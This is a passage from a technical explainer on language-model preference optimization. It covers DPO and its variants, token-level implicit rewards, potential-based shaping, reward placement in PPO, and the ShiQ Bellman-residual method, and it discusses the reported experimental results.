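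The analysis sorts the methods by how they score a completion and by whether their loss is pairwise or pointwise. The score is either the log-ratio to a reference or the log-odds of generating the completion, ln[π/(1 − π)]. Pairwise losses, which include DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend only on the difference between the winner's score and the loser's, though SimPO also subtracts a fixed margin. Pointwise losses, which include NCA, Cal-DPO, APO-Zero and ASFT, push the winner's score up and the loser's down separately.

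On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter model, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and ASFT won 87%. On general instructions, a model of the same size again showed no clear separation between the pairwise and pointwise methods. With Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise methods won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons on the ArenaHard benchmark, and the pointwise methods won 13.5% to 17.3%. Of the 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four, this split gave the largest difference, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. With Mistral 7B, every pairwise method again beat every pointwise one. The type of score made no consistent difference.

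The proposed explanation is that pointwise losses depend on a constant that drops out of pairwise losses, so a model trained with a pointwise loss uses some of its capacity to adjust the overall level of the scores for each prompt. The model has capacity to spare on easy tasks, and neither kind of loss works well on very hard ones, which would explain why the gap appears on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Small controlled experiments support this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis.

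The unmodified two-step procedure also fails for pointwise losses, because β ln Z(x) does not cancel. The study's results for pairwise losses fit the theory better than they may seem to, because each method ran at its own best β. This removes differences in scale, which are almost all that separates the smooth losses when preferences are near 50%. The evidence comes from fixed datasets of single-label pairs and, for instruction following, scores from language-model judges. It provides little information about strongly cyclic preferences or uneven sampling, where the choice of h changes the optimal policy most.

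## Finding the token-level rewards and values

The implicit reward found so far is defined for a whole completion, but a language model chooses one token at a time, and a completion's log-ratio is a sum of one term per token. Standard RLHF has a similar mismatch because it learns a reward for the whole answer and then usually runs proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates values token by token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov and colleagues) rederives DPO in the token-level MDP, which gives each token's term a meaning. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) reached the same identity independently.

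### Adding up the rewards along a completion

Let r(s, a) be any token-level reward. It may be zero until the last token, but it doesn't have to be. Let V be the fixed point of the KL-regularized backup, and let Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), where s′ is the text after token a. The optimal policy is then

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β).

Take logarithms, multiply by β and substitute the definition of Q:

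β ln[π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

Solving for the reward inverts the Bellman equation:

r(s, a) = β ln[π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] + V(s) − V(s′).

Now add up this equation over the tokens of one completion, which passes through the states s₀ = x, s₁, and so on up to the finished text s_T. The value of every intermediate state appears once with a minus sign, for the token that leads to it, and once with a plus sign, for the token that follows. Only V(x) − V(s_T) survives. A finished text has value 0, so

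Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) = V(x) + Σ_t β ln[π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t)].

The token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the completion, and V(x) = β ln Z(x), so this is the equation DPO started from, with the sum of token rewards in place of R(x, y). Both completions in a pair begin at the same prompt, so V(x) cancels from their reward difference and the loss is the same as before. This derivation also gives an equation for a single token, which the derivation for whole completions could not.

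In the notation of Rafailov and colleagues, whose token values include β ln π_ref(a|s), Q − V equals β ln π* instead.

The cancellation also depends on deterministic transitions. Zhong and colleagues write the sum for the general case, where Q contains the average of V(s′) over the possible next states. Each step then leaves a remainder, the gap between that average and the value of the state that occurred. The remainder is zero within a single answer but not in a conversation, where a user's reply can lead to a state of higher or lower value than the average. The log-ratios of the model's tokens can't account for that difference. Rafailov and colleagues name conversations and web-browsing agents as promising uses of their result, and both would need this correction. Their extension to image generation by diffusion avoids the problem because they define each step's action as the next, slightly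 cleaner image, which makes the transition deterministic.

### What a token's log-ratio measures

In the running example, β is 1, the prompt has value ln 1.75, and the state after "a" has value ln 2.5. The last column below gives each token's log-ratio, which equals its reward plus the value of the state after it minus the value of the state before it.

| Token | Reward | Value before | Value after | Log-ratio |
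|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0.560 | 0 | −0.560 |
| a | 0 | 0.560 | 0.916 | 0.357 |
| b | 1.386 | 0.916 | 0 | 0.470 |
| c | 0 | 0.916 | 0 | −0.916 |

The log-ratios of "a" and b add up to 0.827, and adding the prompt's value of 0.560 recovers the reward of ab, ln 4.

Token "a" has a reward of zero but a score of 0.357, because the log-ratio measures an advantage, Q − V, which is how much better a token is than the soft value of the state where the model chose it. Writing "a" makes b possible, and the score includes the value of that possibility. Both c and S end in a reward of zero, but c scores lower because the model chooses it in a state worth 0.916, compared with 0.560 for S.

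Scores are relative to the alternatives in the same state. Because the optimal probabilities sum to one, the average of exp(score/β), weighted by the reference policy, is 1. At the prompt, for example, it is ½ · 10/7 + ½ · 4/7 = 1. The scores in a state therefore can't all be positive, and their average under the reference policy is zero or less. This is one reason a winning answer's likelihood can fall during training. In a state where every continuation is equally good, every token scores zero, however high the reward.

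Reasoning tasks offer a more familiar case. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which a verifier gives a finished answer a reward of 1 or 0. Let p be the probability that the reference policy would succeed if it continued from a given partial text. The average of exp(remaining reward/β) is then 1 − p + p exp(1/β), so

V(s) = β ln(1 − p + p exp(1/β)).

A token before the last has a positive score exactly when it raises p. With β = 0.1, a token that doubles p scores about 0.07, whether p rises from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%.

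All of this describes the optimal policy for the reward r. A trained policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward, so its log-ratios are advantages for some reward. Whether that reward resembles the one the judges had in mind depends on the training data and how the network generalizes from them.

### Many token rewards, one policy

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for a fixed reference and β, rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. Q determines V in every state, and therefore the reward, since r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′). To show that different rewards have different Q-functions, the proof works backward from the ends of the texts to the first token where the rewards differ. All rewards after that token are the same, so V(s′) is the same, and Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′) must differ. This argument relies on the tree structure of text, because in a process that can return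 to an earlier state, what comes after a token may include that token itself.

The result is correct, but it doesn't let anyone recover the reward from the policy. A policy depends only on the differences between the Q values in each state. Adding a constant to all the Q values in a state raises V(s) by the same constant and doesn't change the probabilities, but the one-to-one correspondence means that the new Q belongs to a different reward. In a network, this constant is the overall level of the logits, the raw scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. ShiQ, by Clavier and colleagues, builds on reading those logits as Q values.

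Such shifts change the reward through what reinforcement learning researchers call potential-based shaping. This adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each token, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero for finished texts. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this never changes the optimal policy. For text, this follows from the same telescoping sum as before. The terms added over a completion sum to −Φ(x), which is the same for every completion of the prompt x, so they affect neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

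The log-ratio is a shaped reward, with V as the potential. This gives the paper's main theorem, that every token-level reward has an equivalent of the form β ln(π/π_ref), with the same preferences and the same optimal policy. DPO can therefore express the optimal policy for any token-level reward, even though the only rewards it uses are log-ratios.

The table shows three token rewards for the running example.

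| Token | Reward on b | Log-ratio | Reward on "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | −0.56 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0.36 | 1.39 |
| b | 1.39 | 0.47 | 0 |
| c | 0 | −0.92 | −1.39 |

In the first version, the judges liked "b". In the last, they liked "a" and disliked "c", which corresponds to a potential of ln 4 after "a" and zero at the prompt. Each completion has the same total reward in both versions, so comparisons between whole answers can't distinguish the versions. These comparisons determine only two reward differences, but there are four token rewards, which leaves two free numbers, the potentials at the prompt and after "a". In general, there is one free number for every unfinished text. Finding out which token people approved of would therefore require labels on parts of answers.

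The advantages don't have this ambiguity, because they depend only on the policy. But the data must contain enough comparisons to determine the policy. Suppose the data compare only ab with S. A policy that writes "a" with probability 4/5 and then picks b or c with equal probability fits these comparisons as well as the optimal policy, but it gives "a" a score of 0.47 and b a score of zero. Comparing ab with ac would distinguish the two policies, because the shared token "a" contributes the same log-ratio to both sides and cancels, which isolates the choice between b and c. Two long answers sampled for the same prompt usually diverge within a sentence or so. A label on the pair then gives little information about how to divide the credit among the hundreds of tokens that follow, so the division has to come from the network's own generalization.

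### Altered summaries

To see whether a trained model divides credit sensibly among tokens, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries that people have compared. In one post, the writer had named a salary range of $38,000 to $45,000 at a job interview and received an offer of $38,000. The researchers made a second version of a correct summary, changing the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position. They then colored every token by β times its log-ratio.

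The tokens for the false salary and the false position scored low, while the others, including those between the two errors, scored about the same as in the correct summary. Advantages should behave this way, because they compare each token with what is still possible given the text so far, so accurate words don't lose credit for an earlier mistake. Two more posts with errors of this kind, a "busted knee" and an "iPhone", gave similar results.

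This evidence is suggestive but thin. The researchers chose the posts, inserted errors that plainly contradict them and judged the colors by eye, and they call for a larger study. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) colored a pair of answers from UltraFeedback, a large dataset of rated answers to general instructions, in the same way. DPO's scores were nearly uniform in that example. A few wrong tokens in the losing answer, such as "13", scored lower, but the scores did not reflect subtler differences. That paper proposes a competing variant of DPO and relies on a single picture, so neither study establishes how often the scores identify the tokens that matter.

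### Searching for a better completion

Several methods improve a model's answers by searching among partial texts with a reward model and a separately trained value function. The token-level identity gives a simpler equivalent. For a partial text, add up r + β ln π_ref over its tokens and then add the value V of the state it has reached. By the same telescoping as before, the result is

V(x) + β ln π*(partial text | x).

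V(x) is the same for every candidate, so a search guided by reward and value ranks partial texts in the same order as their probability under the optimal policy. Beam search, which extends a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step, is therefore an approximate search for high reward.

The search maximizes the reward plus β ln π_ref, so it can return a completion with a lower reward if π_ref gives that completion a much higher probability. With IPO's policy for the running example at β = 1, the search would return S instead of ab.

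Rafailov and colleagues tried beam search on their summarization models with three values of β. For 256 held-out posts, GPT-4 compared each model's summary with the one that people had preferred. Using five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10% to 15%. With more beams, the win rate fell and the summaries became extremely long. The researchers interpret this as over-optimization, in which a wider search finds texts that the learned reward scores too highly.

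However, the identity doesn't explain the length. Every additional token lowers a text's total log-probability, so a search for the most probable text should favor short texts. Many beam search libraries divide the log-probability by the length, which removes this bias and could have contributed to the longer outputs. The gain from five beams is also weak evidence for the identity, since beam search has long helped summarization and translation models that had no preference training.

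The same reasoning applies to proxy tuning, which adjusts a large model without training it. At each step, proxy tuning multiplies the large model's token probabilities by the ratio of a small tuned model's probabilities to those of its untuned version. If the small tuned model is optimal, that ratio is exp(advantage/β), so the large model uses advantages that the small one has learned.

### Token scores as rewards for reinforcement learning

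PPO usually receives the learned reward only at the last token. Zhong and colleagues use DPO's token scores to reward the earlier ones as well. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a DPO model, π_dpo, and then runs PPO with the following reward at each token:

β₁ ln[π_dpo(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] − β₂ ln[π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)].

The last token also receives the score that a small conventional reward model gives to the whole answer. The researchers add this score to keep answers from becoming extremely long or short.

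Without the additional score, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · (π_dpo/π_ref)^(β₁/β₂). This is the DPO model if β₁ = β₂, so any improvement at the optimum must come from setting β₁ ≠ β₂ or from the reward model. PPO may also do better than DPO before it reaches an optimum, because it trains on text that the current policy has just generated.

Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model judges answers to general instructions. On AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, the win rate was 27.0% for RTO, 19.5% for PPO and 17.4% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, after a correction for style, it was 20.3% for RTO, 16.2% for PPO and 13.2% for DPO. RTO matched PPO's final result with about an eighth of the data.

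They then varied where the rewards arrive.

| Placement of the reward | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Every token (RTO) | 27.0% | 21.4% |
| End of each sentence | 23.8% | 19.7% |
| End of the answer | 21.1% | 12.1% |
| Every token, total equal to the reward model's score | 27.5% | 19.9% |

The first three rows place the same rewards at different positions, and the results get worse as the rewards arrive later. The last row subtracts the sum of the DPO scores from the final token's reward, so the total is the conventional reward model's score alone. This is an exact case of potential-based shaping, where Φ is β₁ times the log-ratio of the text so far. When the reward comes only at the end, Φ also estimates, up to scale, V(s) − V(x), the improvement in value since the prompt. PPO therefore gets an early estimate of each token's worth, while the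 optimal policy stays the same. Since this version does about as well as RTO, the benefit seems to come from the timing of the DPO scores and not from their total.

The paper also proves that token-level feedback can reduce the number of answers a learner has to try. With a vocabulary of A tokens and answers of length H, finding the best answer from whole-answer rewards can take A^H attempts. With token rewards, A^(ξ+1) attempts are enough if a strong model gives some answer a probability of at least A^(−ξ) and ξ + 1 is below H. For two tokens, length three and ξ = 1, that is four attempts instead of eight. But the proof assumes the learner observes the true token rewards. RTO computes its token scores from whole-answer labels, so the theorem does not show how much true token feedback a DPO model can supply.

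### How stable the scores are

A token's score can change considerably during training. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,000 UltraFeedback examples and tracked the scores on 200 examples at 15 checkpoints. The top fifth of tokens by absolute score early in training and the top fifth late in training overlapped by only 56%.

The scores also varied most where the reference policy's next-token entropy was highest. The rank correlation between this entropy and the variance of the score over the second half of training was 0.86. This is plausibly because a high-entropy reference gives each candidate token a small probability, so a small absolute change in the policy moves the log-ratio a lot. Earlier work found large scores on punctuation and line breaks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to measuring too early in training, since the ranking of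 tokens settles gradually.

Se-DPO multiplies each token's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a "credit", which averages 1 over each answer. A small network computes the credit from the size of the token's current score and the reference model's entropy, and it keeps learning during training. With Llama-3-8B and one set of labels, the win rate rose from DPO's 40.8% to 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 36.2% to 43.3% on Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench, where a judge grades answers individually, the average fell from 8.2 to 6.9 out of 10. It also fell with a second set of labels, and the weak categories were reasoning, coding and math. Credits frozen after a short warmup gained little over DPO, and the Se-DPO paper presents this as proof that credit must keep changing. But the warmup was only about 4% of training, so fixed credits from a fully trained model might still work as well.

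The Bellman equation shows what such weights do to the objective. Let the penalty strength β(s) depend on the state. The equation for one token becomes

β(s) ln[π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s),

and the sum still telescopes to V(x). A loss that multiplies the log-ratio in state s by c(s)β therefore corresponds to a penalty of strength c(s)β in that state. Zhao and colleagues define the credit the other way around, as β divided by the local penalty, and describe a high credit as permission to move further from the reference. A high credit does increase a token's gradient, so the token moves faster at first. At the minimum, however, it takes a smaller log-ratio to account for the same reward, just as with a higher β in ordinary DPO.

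The Se-DPO paper also calls its loss an approximation because the normalizing constants don't cancel between the two answers. Soft values, used in place of these one-step constants, would cancel if the credit depended only on the preceding text. But Se-DPO's credit also depends on the chosen token and the rest of the answer, so the exact correspondence still fails.

Another response to unstable token scores is to sum them over longer stretches. *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ITPO, which sums them within each of the assistant's turns in a conversation. The scores come from a model trained to make the sum of β times its log-ratios predict how well a whole conversation went, without using preference pairs. In math tutoring with simulated students, the ranking of turns quickly came close to its final form,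 while the ranking of tokens took much longer.

The turn scores also agreed fairly well with human judgment. Three experts marked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. ITPO matched 47 of these 64 labels, and a variant that rescales the turn scores to add up to the final outcome matched 48. Random choice would match about 16, and the language model Gemini 3.0 Pro matched 58.

Telescoping could explain why the turn scores are steadier. If the estimated value of a half-finished sentence is too high, the token before that point scores too high and the next token scores too low by the same amount, so the error cancels in the sum. The errors of neighboring tokens should then be negatively correlated. Zhao and colleagues found almost no correlation between neighbors, though they used a different model and different training. Their result suggests that much of the noise is independent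 and averages out.

The token scores had mixed results as rewards for reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues compared them with a single reward for the whole conversation, using GRPO, an algorithm that rates each answer against others to the same prompt. In medical recommendation, the token scores did worse than the single reward (53.1 against 61.7 overall), while ITPO reached 63.1 and its rescaled variant 68.7. In math tutoring, they did better than the single reward (24.5 against 21.4) and slightly better than plain ITPO (23.5). Only the rescaled variant beat both the token scores and the single reward on all three tasks. In conversations, the users' replies also add a remainder that log-ratios can't express, so some disagreement between the scores and the outcomes is unavoidable.

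### Implicit and explicit reward models on new data

A DPO model can rank answers from any source by their log-ratios. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, a separate reward model trained on the same pairs would rank them identically. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto et al., 2024) compared the two in practice, using models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset they were equally good, with the separate model more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the separate model was more accurate in over 90%. The DPO model's accuracy on those pairs was 3% lower on average and 7% lower in the worst case.

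The difference also affected later training. Lin and colleagues took a 2-billion-parameter model after one round of DPO and used each kind of reward model to label new answers for two more rounds. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and to 11.1% with the implicit model's.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that an implicit model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them, contrary to the common explanation that its job is harder because it must learn both. A policy can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while raising the total probability of correct answers by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). If the reference almost never writes a correct answer, the policy may still almost never write one. Razin, Lin and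 colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. On unseen networks, the implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, but it never generated a valid route.

Razin and colleagues instead blame the implicit model's dependence on particular tokens. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the answer, which is similar for answers with similar meanings. The implicit reward adds up log-probabilities of specific tokens. Raising the probability of the preferred answer's tokens lowers the probability of other tokens that would fit there, including synonyms. Razin and colleagues prove that when answers are one token long and internal representations are fixed, the implicit model's accuracy on tokens absent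 from training stays at 50%.

The effect was even stronger in a small experiment where both kinds of model were trained to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four fixed wordings of each. Both kinds ranked every pair correctly on those wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, so training had taught them to prefer disagreement in the new wordings.

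The results are more mixed with more realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit versions of six models of up to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. The explicit versions did better when the test answers were paraphrases or translations into French or Spanish, but the implicit versions were as good or better on math and code. Rafailov and colleagues had likewise pointed to strong results for DPO models as judges of reasoning answers. However, Lin and colleagues found that the implicit model did worse than the explicit one when they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, and also when the prompts stayed the same and only the source of the answers changed. The implicit models' good results on math and code may therefore not extend to every new subject.

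Sensitivity to wording also makes the altered job-offer summary harder to interpret. A low score on the false salary could mean that the model learned to penalize false statements, or only that preference training made those particular tokens less likely. Repeating the test with the same errors in several wordings would help distinguish these explanations.

The shaped version of RTO is less exposed to the problem because an explicit reward model supplies the total reward, and DPO's token scores serve only as a potential. If those scores generalize badly, PPO may learn more slowly, but the optimal policy does not change.

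## Changes to the Bellman equation that keep the optimal policy

Potential-based shaping changes token rewards and values without changing the optimal policy. Several other rewritings of the Bellman equation also keep the optimal policy, so two losses can look very different and still have the same optimum. For example, Clavier and colleagues derived the loss for ShiQ ("shifted Q") through a series of such rewritings. ShiQ trains a language model on single answers with numerical scores instead of preference pairs.

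ShiQ is a form of Q-learning, which learns how valuable each action is and derives the policy from those values. Q-learning can train on text from any source, while methods such as PPO repeatedly need new text from the current model, which is slow to generate. A language model already outputs one logit for each possible next token, so the logits are an obvious choice for the Q-values, but using them this way requires some changes to the Bellman equation.

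### From Q-values to logits

The derivation starts from the KL-regularized Bellman equation with a discount factor of 1:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β ln Σ_a′ π_ref(a′|s′) exp(Q(s′, a′)/β).

The last term is zero when a ends the text. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β). A network could learn Q by minimizing the squared Bellman residual over the tokens in a dataset. The residual is the difference between the two sides of the equation. If the dataset covers every text the reference can produce, only the true Q has zero loss.

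A network trained this way can't generate text by itself. Developers would have to run the reference model next to it, combine the two outputs using β, and adjust standard sampling settings to match. The second theorem avoids this by moving ln π_ref into the logits. Define g(s, a) = Q(s, a)/β + ln π_ref(a|s), and write v_g(s) = ln Σ_a exp g(s, a) for the overall level of the logits in a state. Substituting g into the equation gives

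β g(s, a) = r(s, a) + β ln π_ref(a|s) + β v_g(s′).

The softmax of g is proportional to π_ref exp(Q/β), so the optimal policy does not change. Developers can now sample from one model in the usual way.

The third theorem concerns the start of training. Fine-tuning begins at the reference model, so g begins as the reference logits, ℓ_ref. If every reward is zero, the reference is already optimal and training should not change it. But ℓ_ref(s, a) = ln π_ref(a|s) + v_ref(s), and substituting this into the equation with r = 0 leaves a residual of β[v_ref(s) − v_ref(s′)]. The softmax doesn't depend on the level of the logits, so ordinary language-model training doesn't push v_ref to stay constant along a text or to be zero at the end. The loss is therefore positive even though the policy is optimal. With a separate logit for every state and token, training would correct only the levels. In a network,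 whose logits share weights, it will probably change the policy as well.

The remedy is to shift the logits by the reference's level, ℓ(s, a) = g(s, a) + v_ref(s), which gives

β[ℓ(s, a) − ℓ_ref(s, a)] = r(s, a) + β[v_ℓ(s′) − v_ref(s′)].

With zero rewards, ℓ = ℓ_ref now solves the equation exactly. The shift adds the same amount to every logit in a given state, so the policy doesn't change. Clavier and colleagues derive this step as potential-based shaping with −βv_ref as the potential. B-coder, an earlier method for writing code, handled the same problem with an additional value network that needed its own pretraining.

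In the running example, suppose the reference logits are 3 for both tokens at the prompt and 1 for both tokens after "a". Each available token still has probability 1/2. The table shows the three solutions with β = 1.

| Token | Reference logit | Q | g | ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 3 | 0 | −0.69 | 3.00 |
| a | 3 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 3.92 |
| b | 1 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 2.39 |
| c | 1 | 0 | −0.69 | 1.00 |

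The softmax of either g or ℓ gives "a" probability 5/7 and b probability 4/5, as before. If all rewards were zero, the reference logits would satisfy the equation for ℓ exactly, but in the equation for g they would have residuals of 3.69 for S, 2 for "a" and 1.69 for b and c.

The last column exceeds the reference logit by exactly Q. In general, ℓ − ℓ_ref = Q/β at the solution. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) likewise states that this difference is proportional to the Q-values. This holds only if the loss fixes the additive constant in each state's logits. DPO's loss depends only on probabilities, so after DPO the difference may differ from Q/β by any constant in each state.

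Other small changes can alter the objective. Dropping β ln π_ref from the equation for g raises the probability of ab from 4/7 to 2/3 and lowers that of S from 2/7 to 1/6. The resulting policy is optimal for an objective with an entropy bonus instead of a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Averaging log-likelihoods over tokens also changes the optimal policy. One can test a proposed rewriting by comparing its solution with g. The softmax policy is the same only if, in each state, the two sets of logits differ by the same amount for every action.

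### Reading a model's raw logits as Q-values

Several papers treat the raw logits of a pretrained or fine-tuned model as Q-values. Any logits are Q-values for some reward. If the reward of each token is defined as r(s, a) = ℓ(s, a) − v_ℓ(s′), the logits solve the Bellman equation with an entropy bonus and β = 1. For the reference logits above, these rewards are 3 for S, 1.31 for "a" and 1 for b and c. Different levels would give different rewards with the same policy. The logits need not be Q-values for a reward chosen in advance, such as whether the final answer is correct.

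Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) rely on this stronger reading in *Supervised Optimism Correction*. They assume that a fine-tuned model's logits satisfy the Bellman equation with zero reward before the end of the text, and conclude from this that the log-probability of a partial text equals the logit of its last token minus the level at the prompt. For the reference's completion ab, the log-probability is ln(1/4), or −1.39, but the last logit minus the prompt's level is 1 − 3.69 = −2.69.

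They then add a term to the fine-tuning loss that raises v_ℓ on good answers, and report better results on math problems with beam search. Training can lower that term without limit by adding the same constant to all the logits in a state, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Any effect on the answers must therefore come from how the term changes the shared weights, and the Bellman argument doesn't explain that effect.

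Demonstrations alone cannot single out one Q, because the log-likelihood of the expert's text is the same for every choice of levels. The stronger reading is usually defended on the grounds that next-token prediction is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behavior. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves such an equivalence for supervised fine-tuning, but the value terms in the proof telescope, leaving only the log-likelihood. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a related proof that assumes near-optimal demonstrations, but even perfect demonstrations would not determine the levels.

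In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also assume that pretrained logits are soft Q-values and extract token rewards from them to train reasoning models. The assumption matters less here because they add a potential that contains the same state values with the opposite sign. The state values cancel, so the final reward contains only log-probabilities and KL divergences. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) uses the safer formula Q = β ln π + V, which treats the state value as a separate quantity.

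### Spreading a final reward over the whole answer

Most answers receive a score only at the end, and one-step equations pass it back slowly. With a separate logit for each state and token, the first update changes only the last token's logit and the second also changes the logit of the token before it, so a 500-token answer needs 500 updates before the score affects its first token.

The fourth theorem fixes this. Because ln π_ℓ(a|s) = ℓ(s, a) − v_ℓ(s), the equation for ℓ becomes

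β[v_ℓ(s) − v_ref(s)] = r(s, a) − β ln[π_ℓ(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] + β[v_ℓ(s′) − v_ref(s′)].

Adding this up from token t to the end cancels all the later levels. With a single reward R(x, y) for the answer, the result is

β[v_ℓ(s_t) − v_ref(s_t)] = R(x, y) − β ln[π_ℓ(y_≥t|s_t) / π_ref(y_≥t|s_t)],

where y_≥t is the rest of the answer from token t on. Subtracting the equation for t + 1 from the equation for t gives back the one-step equation, so both forms have the same solution and the same optimal policy. ShiQ's loss adds up the squared difference between the two sides over every t, so one update spreads the score to all the tokens.

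Multi-step versions of ordinary Q-learning usually need importance weights, which multiply each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced it. Without a penalty, the value of a state is the return when every later action is the best one, but the data also contain other actions. In the running example, the hard-maximum value of the prompt is ln 4, while the text ac receives no reward. Importance weights correct for this mismatch, but they are products over many tokens and can become extremely large or small.

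ShiQ's equation makes the correction with the log-ratio. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gives 1.39 − 0.83 = 0.56 for ab and 0 + 0.56 = 0.56 for ac, and both equal the prompt's value. The equality holds for each text separately, so it doesn't matter which model or person wrote the text.

In *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues introduced this idea as path consistency learning, using an entropy bonus instead of a reference policy. They also proved the converse, that any policy and value function satisfying the one-step equation everywhere must be optimal. *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (2021) applied path consistency to the logits of a language model and combined one-step with multi-step losses. According to Clavier and colleagues, this method needed an extra copy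 of the network and did not penalize moving away from a reference model.

Squaring the residual works here because the next state is deterministic. If the next state were random, the average squared residual would include the variance of its value, and minimizing it would favor the wrong function. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this the double-sampling problem, because the standard correction requires two independent samples of the next state. The problem does not arise when the model generates a single answer, but it does in a conversation with unpredictable user replies.

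### What ShiQ learns and DPO cancels

At the prompt, ShiQ's equation is the one DPO starts from, with the value V(x) = β ln Z(x) written as β[v_ℓ(x) − v_ref(x)]. DPO subtracts the equations for two answers to the same prompt, which cancels V(x). ShiQ needs only one answer per prompt, but that answer must have a numerical score, and the model must learn V(x) and the value of every later prefix.

Z(x) is a sum over all possible completions, whereas v_ℓ(x) is a sum over the vocabulary and easy to compute. The two agree only after training has moved the logits to the right level. This level doesn't affect the text the model generates, so ShiQ can, in effect, use it to store the quantity that DPO avoids computing.

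Two other methods lie between these approaches. Direct reward optimization (DRO) trains on single scored answers and learns V(x) with a second network. Contrastive policy gradient (CoPG) takes two scored answers to the same prompt and applies a squared loss to the difference between their equations, so V(x) cancels as in DPO.

Clavier and colleagues also prove that every minimum of ShiQ still gives the optimal policy when only the prompt's equation is used. In the running example, this version leaves the level of the logits after "a" undetermined, which doesn't affect the policy. The equations for later prefixes therefore don't change the objective. They provide more training signal from each answer and can use rewards given partway through it.

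### Experiments with ShiQ

In the three-option test from the first section, only ShiQ and CoPG reached the optimal policy, ShiQ slightly sooner. With a uniform reference and β = 0.5, that policy chooses the options with probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Because the labels always agreed, DPO's loss kept pushing the first probability toward 1. The test has only one decision per episode, so it does not involve the multi-step equation. DPO also learned only from which option won, while the other methods learned from the rewards.

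The second test used a 5×5 grid in which an agent moves one square at a time. The data combined paths from the optimal policy with random ones. When the only reward was 7 at the far corner, all the methods found it. When the reward was split into 4 on an edge square and 3 at the corner, only ShiQ reliably collected both. DPO and CoPG learned from one comparison or total for each path, while ShiQ learned from data showing where each reward occurred. Comparing totals can in principle also identify the optimal policy, so ShiQ's advantage here is in learning from limited data and training.

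Clavier and colleagues then fine-tuned Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, and scored its answers with a learned reward model. On HH, Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, ShiQ and CoPG reached similar rewards at similar KL divergences from the reference. DPO and DRO covered a narrower range of rewards. The version of DRO tested had no value network, so this result is weak evidence about the original method. On UltraFeedback, ShiQ again matched CoPG, and DPO reached similar rewards but moved much further from the reference.

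ShiQ had its clearest advantage on BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model calls software functions over several turns and gets a reward for each turn. It earned more total reward than multi-turn versions of DPO and CoPG. The test set had only 40 examples, so a success rate near one half would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

In ablations, ShiQ did worse on both HH and BFCL-V3 without subtracting the reference's levels, and on HH its loss started higher, as the theory predicts. The one-step version failed to pass the final score back on HH. The version with an equation only at the prompt, or at the start of each turn, did as well as full ShiQ on both datasets. These experiments support subtracting the reference's levels and adding up the steps, but they don't show a benefit from fitting a value at every prefix.

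All of these runs used fixed datasets and only a few benchmarks. The theorems require data that cover every answer the reference policy could give, which no real dataset does. ShiQ also depends on a reliable reward model, because it optimizes whatever scores it receives. Its only protection against errors in those scores is the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can exploit them.

### Later Bellman-residual methods

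Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (TBRM), tested a close relative of ShiQ on text that the model generated during training. Its loss for one answer is

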